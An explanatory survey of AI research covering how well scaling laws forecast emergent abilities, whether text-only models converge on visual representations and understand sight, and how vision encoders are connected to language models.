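For the fit, OpenAI used only problems that every model in it could solve at least once, given enough attempts. So the thousandfold forecast was about how much better GPT-4 would get at something that much smaller models could already occasionally do. It did not predict when a new ability would appear. (OpenAI has also never said how much compute GPT-4 took, so nobody outside can attach a number of FLOP to the result.)

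OpenAI's example of a hard-to-predict ability is a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model reads about a bet and has to judge whether it was worth taking. If someone accepts a bet with a 90% chance of a heavy loss and happens to win, the right answer is still no. But in the worked examples that come first, the good bets all win and the bad ones all lose, so a model may answer according to who won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows models starting near chance on this task and dropping below it at around $10^{22}$ FLOP, presumably because they got better at picking up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI doesn't report a forecast for this task, so this isn't strictly a failed prediction, but extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

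### How many tasks follow a regular law?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable line as loss fell. On the others, scores either got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Results on the same task could also differ between laboratories. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down with scale in one project but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a reading comprehension test, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

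The share of tasks that can be forecast may be higher than 39%, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as regular only if a simple transformation turned its trend into a straight line. An orderly S-curve would have failed that test. They also used data from just two projects. More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, without assuming a particular formula. The method still needs those earlier scores, but its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-curves.

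### The trouble with wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a separate problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from twelve such tests through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

The researchers first measured the probability of the right answer among everything the model might have written next. On a set of science questions, this probability rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, as the tests do, that share dropped to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship with compute further.

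The cause is the probability the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model is right, but if one of them gets 0.5, it is wrong. As models grow, they tend to put more probability on the wrong options as well as the right one, by amounts that can differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change the mark on one question without causing an opposite change on another.

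Schaeffer had earlier used the Brier score to argue that jumps come from harsh scoring, but this metric was hardly any more predictable. So a smoother metric can remove a jump and still leave the score hard to predict.

### Forecasting from models that score zero

When every existing model lacks an ability, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that such models can still provide a signal if they are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a higher loss, and so earlier in its original training, than a model that is only given a few examples in its prompt. The more examples used for fine-tuning, the earlier this happens.

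They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data, $D$. They modelled the score as flat until the loss fell to a threshold $E$ and rising in a straight line after that, with

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

Reducing $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when models will show the ability without fine-tuning. This forecast was checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

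On MMLU, the first models to beat chance had taken 4.3 times as much compute as the best model behind the earliest successful forecast. The lead was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. That is a generous margin, since by Kaplan and colleagues' formula it takes nearly three times the compute to bring a loss of 2 down by 0.1. (Many of the forecasts came much closer.)

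Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, a programming test called APPS. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no model of that size to check the prediction against.

Van Adrichem and colleagues leave the models alone and make the test easier. In one version they show the model the first part of a worked solution, and in another they show the whole solution with some of the words masked. A larger hint raises scores smoothly, much as more compute does. With $H$ for the size of the hint, they fit a single formula to all the results:

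$$S(C,H) = \max\!\left(F,\; s_0 + \frac{s_1-s_0}{1+e^{-(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right).$$

$F$ is a floor on the score, included for models that score almost nothing. Compute and hints enter the same sum, so one unit of hint has the same effect as $\beta_2/\beta_1$ orders of magnitude more compute. Fitting the curve to small models with hints and then setting $H=0$ therefore forecasts how larger models will score without hints. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K until $10^{22}$ FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9\times10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored more than 7%.

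For the longest forecasts, the researchers had a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the small model's choice of each token. Using only models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, they predicted the score of the $10^{23}$ FLOP model to within 3 points, while the standard curve missed by 13. Across five model families and three tests, forecasts that used hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve.

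This is the best evidence so far that models that barely have an ability can be used to predict it at a thousand times their compute. But the predictions were made when the large models already existed, and they depended on training several copies of each small model. With one copy at each level of compute, the average error of the long-range method rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one would expect if chance affects which training runs learn a skill.

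Patel and colleagues look for partial ability differently, by showing a model an expert's solution and measuring, among other things, how often it would have chosen the expert's next token. Combinations of these measures ranked the 18 models with a correlation of 0.81, and halved the error in forecasting a model's later scores across an 18-fold increase in compute.

Researchers may sometimes be able to see an ability forming inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when, during training, a model will develop induction heads, which are attention heads that help it copy earlier patterns. Its method passed a blind test registered beforehand. But this requires knowing which internal change to watch for, and researchers rarely know that for more complicated abilities.

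### Why autonomy is harder to forecast

To predict the compute at which an ability will appear, a forecaster needs a test that measures degrees of success, small models that at least partly succeed on it, and training methods that don't change much between the small models and the large one.

The test is the easiest part of forecasting task autonomy, since jobs vary in length and a model can finish some of them. Getting a signal from weak models is harder. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the job, but they haven't tried this for forecasting. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning would work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Repeated attempts are also expensive. One attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs roughly \$3,000 to \$5,000 with a frontier model,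 and the GSM8K forecasts used 64 attempts per problem for each copy of a model, before any hints.

Improvements in training methods are the bigger obstacle to prediction. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected the scores of about 7,000 models and estimated, for each amount of training compute, the score that only the top 2% exceeded. On four of six tests, the limit estimated from older models also held for newer ones. On difficult maths, the limit kept rising because developers were getting more out of the same compute. Maths was also one of the tests on which base models scored well below models given further training. Autonomy is probably similar, since agents also owe much of their skill to training that comes after text prediction. If so, any estimate of the compute that autonomy requires will soon be out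 of date.

Independence has a less natural scale. A tester could give marks for renting a server or earning some money, but a system that can do half of what it needs to survive doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of surviving. Initiative is hard even to test, because a tester who sets a task has already supplied the goal.

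## What does a model trained only on text learn about sight, and is it understanding?

Text contains some information about how things look. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text arrange colour names in much the way people perceive the colours, and that larger models match human perception more closely. Models can learn this from which words appear together. For example, "red" and "orange" both appear in descriptions of sunsets and autumn leaves.

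### Drawing by writing code

A text model can also draw by writing a program that produces a picture. Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, tested this with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models for code in one of four drawing languages, then ran it. Each request was for an arrangement of simple shapes, one of a thousand common objects, or a whole scene described in a caption. They scored each picture with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image fits a caption, by checking how high the right caption ranked among all the captions of that type.

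The models drew many recognisable objects and scenes, including a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake. They were worse at textures, exact shapes and objects that should touch, and they had trouble drawing digits. Criticism helped, even though it consisted only of telling the model that its code didn't accurately represent the object and asking how it could do better. After 20 rounds of this, GPT-3.5 drew about as well as GPT-4. Picking the best of several independent attempts helped less, so the gain didn't come just from having more tries.

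The models were much worse at recognising drawings. Sharma and colleagues had people sketch objects and scenes in a simple paint program that recorded each step as code, then asked the models to pick the right label out of five. GPT-4 scored 23% on objects and 21% on scenes, where guessing would score 20%. The best result was GPT-3.5's 38% on scenes. Unlike people, the models often failed to recognise things they could draw very well.

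The sketches the models failed on were unconventional, which suggests that some of their skill at drawing was recall of standard ways to draw things. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a way to check this by asking for the same object rotated or upside down and forbidding the ready-made rotation command. Across the paper's range of altered tasks, models did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions.

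Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, set newer models a cleaner version of the recognition task. A short program draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in shuffled order, and the model has to count the shapes of each kind. The code contains everything needed for the answer, but the task is far easier for anyone who can picture the result. Text-only models from Alibaba and the French company Mistral did badly. So did versions of the same models with further training on images, unless they received the picture itself, in which case they did well. Learning to interpret pictures had not taught them to visualise what they read, so one can't put the failure down simply to a lack of visual training. (Singh and colleagues did get an improvement by training a model to produce, from the code alone, the internal activity it would have had with the picture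 in front of it.)

Sharma and colleagues also used the language models' drawings to train a vision network. They blended about 80,000 drawings into 1.3 million training images and used no photographs at this stage. Then they froze the network and trained a single extra layer to sort real photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection. It got 36% right, compared with 56% for a network trained on real photographs and 4% for an untrained one. GPT-4 may have been trained on images, but leaving out its drawings only reduced the accuracy to 34%.

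The 36% is limited evidence that text teaches a model how things look, because a network trained on abstract patterns from ordinary graphics programs, with no language model involved, reached 45%. Varied shapes and textures are useful training material whatever they depict, and the language models' drawings had little texture. The drawings themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that text teaches about as much detail as a child's picture book shows.

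### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns every input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations grow more alike as the models get larger and more capable, even if one model has seen only images and the other only text. They think the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with photographs and captions as two sets of shadows of the same objects. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea took shape in early 2023, when scaling was improving models at many kinds of tasks and it was unclear why.

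Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect different models' representations of the world to converge. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a model that does a great many tasks. If there is a best representation, a bigger network is more likely to find it. Training also tends to produce simple solutions, which should lead different networks to the same one.

They also have a mathematical argument, for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. If $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are its representations of observations $a$ and $b$, the ideal solution makes their similarity

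$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur near each other. If gulls turn up near harbours ten times as often as they would by chance, the first term is $\log 10$, whether one counts photographs or sentences. Swapping each picture for its description changes none of the probabilities, so an image model and a text model should arrive at the same similarities. Colours roughly bear this out. Huh and colleagues counted which colours appear together in photographs and recovered much the same layout as language models get from text.

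But real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. No caption can convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and nobody can photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the amount of information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

### Measuring agreement

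To test the hypothesis, one needs a way to compare lists of numbers from two networks that have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead of the numbers themselves:

1. Take $n$ images with captions. Give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each item, find the $k$ other items whose images the vision model represents most similarly.
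3. Do the same with the captions and the language model.
4. Work out what fraction of the $k$ neighbours appear on both lists.
5. Average this over all the items.

In symbols, if $V_k(i)$ and $T_k(i)$ are the vision and text neighbours of item $i$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_k(i)\cap T_k(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose there are five items (a husky in the snow, a snowplough, a poodle on a sofa, a cat on a sofa and a sports car) and $k$ is 2. For the husky, the vision model might pick the snowplough, because both pictures have a white background, and the poodle. The language model might pick the poodle and the cat, because their captions are also about pets. The models share one neighbour out of two, the poodle, so the husky scores 0.5. If the other items score 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, the overall score is the average, 0.5.

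That score is no better than chance. Two unrelated models would share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, which here is 2/4, or 0.5. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing the size of the collection.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between language and vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten nearest neighbours. The chance score was about 0.01 and the maximum was 1. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, with scores of up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

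### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement between vision and language models was poor but looked good because the image collection was small. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both models pick it for lack of anything better. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their matches differ even though both are sensible.

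So Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score was 0.135 in the original collection and 0.008 among 15 million images from the web. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the examples they inspected, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that they had failed to filter out. When they compared two vision models, or two language models, in the same large collections, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

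The score between images and text also held steady as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was always 1% of the total. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is about 1%, so it had only tested whether the models agree on roughly which items are similar.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that 0.008 is still far above chance. Two unrelated models that each picked ten neighbours from 15 million images would share, on average, fewer than one in a million of them, so the observed score is about 12,000 times the chance level. (Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, but that fits the chance level for one million images.) They answer that the ratio is the wrong measure, because models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. Suppose two models sort 15 million images into the same 15,000 categories of 1,000 images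 each, but disagree completely about which images within a category are most alike. They would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, or 15,000 times the chance level, while agreeing only on the categories.

The example also shows that "coarse" is relative. A text-trained model that could sort captions into thousands of the categories a vision model finds in photographs would have learned a lot from text.

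The trend with scale looks weaker too. Among a million images, with ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer agreed noticeably better with the vision model. Koepke and colleagues then went back to the original 1,024 items and tested 55 language models, including many newer ones. Agreement levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average did. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. They also kept the vision model fixed or nearly so, and agreement might keep rising if both sides grew.

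Longer captions did not bring language models into close agreement with vision models. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, then compared how each model ranks the distances between all the photographs. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and reached only about 0.55 (where 1 is the same order), while vision models agreed with one another at about 0.82 to 0.95. When the researchers kept just the three strongest patterns of variation in each representation, agreement between vision and language models rose to 0.75, so the two kinds of model arrange the photographs similarly overall but differ in the details.

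One of their results fits that summary less well. Within a single ImageNet category, agreement between vision models and language models was 77% to 85% of the level among vision models, compared with 51% to 58% for the whole collection. If text models captured nothing finer than categories, agreement within a category should have been close to zero.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures of similarity rise automatically as networks get wider, and that searching for the best match among many layers favours deep networks. They corrected for both by comparing the scores with those obtained after shuffling the captions. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement on which items are neighbours remained, but agreement on how far away those neighbours are did not. They call this the Aristotelian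 version of the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues reply that these "local" neighbourhoods again contained about 1% of the collection, so the remaining agreement was the same coarse kind.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on two modalities will learn the same representation if their training examples relate the same states of the same world. A training method based on this proof gave better alignment than language models with 70 billion parameters, whose alignment improves only slowly with size. This is evidence that the right training can produce convergence, and some evidence against the idea that scaling up ordinary text prediction will do so. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch is a property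 of the data, so it should persist at any scale.

Even if the representations in text and image models matched perfectly, it would be open to doubt whether the text model understood sight. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations line up across modalities, but finds no good reason to think that they reflect a deeper reality behind the data.

### Telling a text model to "see"

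These comparisons use a model's representation of a caption without asking the model to imagine what the caption describes. A person who reads "Nasi goreng Pattaya" may picture nothing until someone asks what it looks like. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tried a similar request on Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba trained only on text. They gave the model a caption, told it to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described, and let it write 128 tokens. Then they averaged its internal activity over those tokens and compared the result with the internal activity of models trained only on images or only on sounds.

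Instructing the largest Qwen3 model to see brought its representations closer to the vision model's and further from the audio model's, and instructing it to hear did the opposite. Without any instruction, the model wrote about where the dish nasi goreng Pattaya is popular, and the dish's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

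The instruction raised agreement only if the model wrote something. When the researchers took the representation straight from the caption, adding the instruction lowered agreement. Removing the sensory words from the model's writing also reduced agreement, and so did adding ten random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene. Larger models agreed more closely with the vision and audio models when they received the matching instruction.

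Wang and colleagues used the neighbour score on about a thousand items, so Koepke's objection applies here too, and the improvement may be only in coarse structure. They gave a Qwen3 model written descriptions of images and asked it yes-or-no questions about the images. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score only from 64.8 to 67.1 and didn't improve calculation or translation. The experiment shows that a text model has visual knowledge it doesn't use by default. The instruction gives the model no information about the image beyond the description.

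### Rating words as people do

Psychologists have asked volunteers to rate thousands of words on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, or how strongly they experience its meaning through sight or leg movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions for 4,442 words and correlated the models' ratings with people's.

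| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sight alone | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models' ratings of how good or bad a word is correlated with people's ratings at above 0.9. The correlations were much weaker for ratings related to the senses and movement, as one would expect if text leaves out some of what people learn from having bodies.

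Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better because its training included images. Across the 18 kinds of rating, GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on those more closely related to sight, with a correlation of 0.77. That is suggestive, but GPT-4 also improved on leg movement, and it differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI never published. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included images.

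In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People tend to mention feelings and experiences, while the models mentioned fewer inner states and more words that are merely associated with the target. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at more than 0.37, although groups of people correlate with each other at above 0.9. Larger models did not match people's answers any better than smaller ones.

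When the researchers instead asked for ratings of 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, such as colour, taste and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did do better. Ratings of sensory qualities still lagged furthest behind. So a model may be able to rate how much colour matters to a word when asked, yet not draw on colour unprompted, much like the Qwen3 models that needed a prompt telling them to see.

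Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more scale and more text probably won't close the gap. Scale didn't help with the free lists, which supports the claim about scale. Their evidence for the claim about text is weaker, because several of the models they tested can take in images and still show the gap. If a lack of images caused the gap, those models should have done better than the others.

### Words that lead only to other words

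In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols that a system manipulates can come to mean anything to the system itself. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. He argued that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses. For example, "red" has to be tied to seeing red, and other words can then build on words like that.

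A language model seems to know words only through other words, as if it had learned them from a dictionary. One response is to deny that meaning must be tied to anything outside language. The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Language models clearly learn many of these relations, such as which colours are similar to each other.

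In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get around the grounding problem, the problem of how words connect to the world, without solving it. People made that connection by seeing and touching things and by being answerable to others for what they said, and the models use the patterns this left in the text. On this view, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France.

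But much human knowledge is second-hand in the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that language is a causal link to the world. Most people who can think about Barack Obama have never met him. They picked up the name from newspapers and conversations, and the chain of people using it leads back to Obama. That chain also extends to a language model's training text. Floridi and colleagues could answer that newspaper readers have met other people, so they have some first-hand experience to build on, while a text model has none.

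Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, also philosophers, offer a different defence. They argue that a model's internal states might refer to things in the world if those states track the things and training has given them that function, for example when people correct the model's answers. Floridi and colleagues hold that even this connection to the world is borrowed from the people who wrote the text. They object similarly to systems that take in images, which they describe as processing digital representations of sensor data. It is hard to see what a model could do on any test that would meet so strict a standard for grounding.

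### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to argue against text-only learning. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting how each speaker will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them, pretending to be the other.

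The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, the octopus gets by with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that nobody can learn meaning from words alone.

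The octopus is at an unfair disadvantage, though, because it has heard only two people chatting, while a language model has read survival guides, news reports of bear attacks and woodworking manuals. Someone who has always lived in a city and only read about bears could still give sensible advice, so perhaps the octopus fails because it has heard too little, not because it has no eyes. Bender and Koller can respond that the model is then just passing on what other people worked out, which leaves the question of whether second-hand knowledge counts as understanding.

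They predict, as part of their claim, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", as Chalmers quotes them. The word "sufficiently" lets anyone dismiss a pass by calling the test too easy, so the prediction is of little use unless someone names the test in advance. Counting shapes from code would be a reasonable choice because memorised advice doesn't help with it, and the text-only models did fail it. But the models trained on images failed it too, which makes it harder to attribute the failure to a lack of contact with the world.

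### What language leaves out

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun raised a different objection in 2022, arguing that language conveys only a small part of what people know. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description, and people rarely write down obvious facts, such as what happens to the soup when someone tilts the bowl. They concluded that a language model's common sense must be shallow because its "knowledge begins and ends with more words".

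Unlike the dictionary problem, this is a matter of degree, and there is evidence on both sides. Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image processing on exams such as those for law school, and the scores were usually equal or very close. Other studies he cites found that text-only models represent colours and directions in space almost exactly as models trained on images do. We would expect bigger differences if the senses supplied most of what matters.

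But those exams consist mainly of words, so they are a poor test of what words leave out. Word ratings and the 15-million-image comparison are better tests, and text-only models do fall short on them. Browning and LeCun seem to be right about fine sensory detail. How much this limits a model depends on its task; preparing tax returns, for example, doesn't require knowing how silk feels.

### Could anything think without senses?

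Many of these objections share an argument: language models have no senses, thinking requires senses, and therefore language models don't think. Chalmers disputes the second premise. He imagines a being with no senses or mental images that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems contradictory, and if such a being is possible, thinking doesn't always require senses.

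It could also think about more than arithmetic. Ideas such as "I", "cause" and "object" don't obviously depend on sight or touch, so it could wonder what causes its thoughts and speculate about the laws of an outside world. If it could also exchange messages, it could learn about Obama, water and history, but it would never fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary can talk knowledgeably about red, but she doesn't fully understand it until she leaves the room and sees it.

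One weak point is the assumption that whatever people can imagine is possible. People could once imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but it turned out there is no such thing. Scientists might likewise discover that thinking is a process that depends on senses. Chalmers considers several theories of this kind, such as the theory that all concepts are built from sensory ones, and finds the evidence for them weak, especially for mathematical concepts. Chalmers also grants that a human born without any senses would very probably never develop thought.

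Chalmers argues that a lack of senses is not enough to prove that language models don't think, but he doesn't claim that they do.

### Which of these disputes could evidence settle?

Imagine that Floridi and Chalmers watch a text-only model advise someone about a bear. They could agree that the advice is good, that it came from text written by people who had encountered bears, and that the model has never encountered one. They might still disagree about whether the model understands what a bear is. That disagreement would be about what the word "understand" should require, so no experiment would settle it. They could disagree in the same way about whether second-hand grounding is really grounding.

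Other disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure whether text models keep becoming more similar to vision models, how much sensory detail text contains, and whether a model can tell from a drawing's code what the drawing looks like. So far, models seem to learn the broad layout of the visual world and some of its detail from text, with diminishing returns from scale.

"Red" is a harder case because fully understanding it may take the experience of seeing red, as Chalmers suggests. If so, there may be a real fact about whether a given model understands the word, but neighbour scores and word ratings cannot show whether a system has experiences.

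Huh and colleagues stress that, even if they are right about convergence, a model trained only on text can't immediately process images. They compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who knows shapes by touch would recognise them on first seeing them. Studies of children born blind who later gained sight suggest that they can't at first, but that they learn to quickly. If text models are similar, connecting one to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers the model can use, should take far less training than teaching it about the visual world from scratch.

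## What has to be added before a text model can interpret an image?

A language model can only take as input the tokens in its vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) defines the vocabulary as a finite set, typically of tens of thousands of tokens. A table learned in training gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the rest of the network works only with those vectors. A photograph has no entry in the table, and making the model bigger doesn't create one, because it only adds layers or makes the vectors longer.

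Someone could give a text model an image by typing out its colour values. But even a small photograph, 224 pixels on each side, has 150,528 of these values, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can read far more, but almost nobody writes out images this way, so a text-trained model would have few examples to learn from.

The layers after the embedding table accept any vector of the right length, so engineers can bypass the table and supply vectors made from an image.

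### From a photograph to 576 tokens

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common method. Suppose someone shows the paper's model a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks what the dog is carrying.

1. Software cuts the photograph into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image gives 196.
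2. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. It also compares the patches with one another, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect the fact that the fur belongs to a dog.
3. The software resizes the result to a fixed 576 vectors, enough for a 24 × 24 grid.
4. A small network, the connector, converts each of these vectors, $v_i$, into a vector $z_i$ of the length that the language model uses. The simplest connector is a linear map, $z_i = Wv_i + b$, where training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$.
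5. The language model receives the 576 image tokens together with the question and predicts the answer one token at a time, perhaps "a tennis ball".

The image tokens don't stand for words. One might represent some wet fur and the edge of a ball, and no entry in the token table matches that.

Training uses the familiar loss, counted only over the words of the answer. If the question is $q$ and the correct answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

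$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{576},\,q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Backpropagation can trace an error in the answer back through the language model to the connector. This works even if the language model is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed.

### When a linear map was enough

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested how simple the connector can be. They froze a vision encoder and GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only a linear map between them on about 3 million captioned images. With CLIP as the encoder, the map turns 3,072 numbers into 4,096, so it has about 12.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of GPT-J's total.

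This linear map was enough for GPT-J to describe pictures. On two standard tests, its captions scored higher than those of a system in which the researchers also trained the image encoder and some extra layers in the language model. A linear map can stretch, rotate and mix the numbers in a vector, but it can't learn a rule such as "ignore this number if that one is high". So the image encoder and GPT-J must already have organised some of their information in similar ways, which fits the coarse agreement that Koepke and others found between text and vision models.

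Caption accuracy depended heavily on the encoder. On photographs of animals, the captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, which had learned from images with captions. The figure was 43% with an encoder trained to sort images into named categories, and only 13% with BEIT, which was trained on images alone. BEIT's mistakes were sensible, more like calling a squirrel a rabbit than a bus, and further training on named categories greatly improved its captions. The best results therefore came from encoders that had already learned to group images into roughly the categories that words name, so they aren't evidence that a text model can be connected as easily to a purely visual one.

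Merullo and colleagues also asked questions about images, and compared the results with those of a "blind" GPT-J that got the questions but no image. With four worked examples in the prompt, the CLIP version scored 40.3% and the blind one 37.0%. With no examples the gap was wider, 33.3% against 20.6%, but connecting an untrained image encoder also raised the score, to 25.3%. The captions are much better evidence that the model was getting information from the images.

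### What the text contributes

The connector is the same whether the language model was trained on novels or computer code, so Han's team could vary the training text and see how it affected the finished system. They trained their own language models, with 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and ran over 100 controlled experiments, which took 500,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments used models with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of text, and the two longest runs used 1 trillion tokens.

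In the standard set-up, each model then received the same visual training. The researchers first trained the connector on 1 million captioned images, with the encoder and the language model frozen. Then they trained the combined system on 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, of which about 2 million included an image. They tested it on 16 sets of questions in four groups:

- general questions about what is in a picture
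- knowledge questions, such as science diagrams and maths problems
- reading text and charts
- "vision-centric" tasks, such as counting objects and judging depth

Training on more text and using larger models generally improved scores, even though the visual training stayed the same. The gains were uneven. Scores for reading text and charts depended much more on the model's size than on how much text it was trained on.

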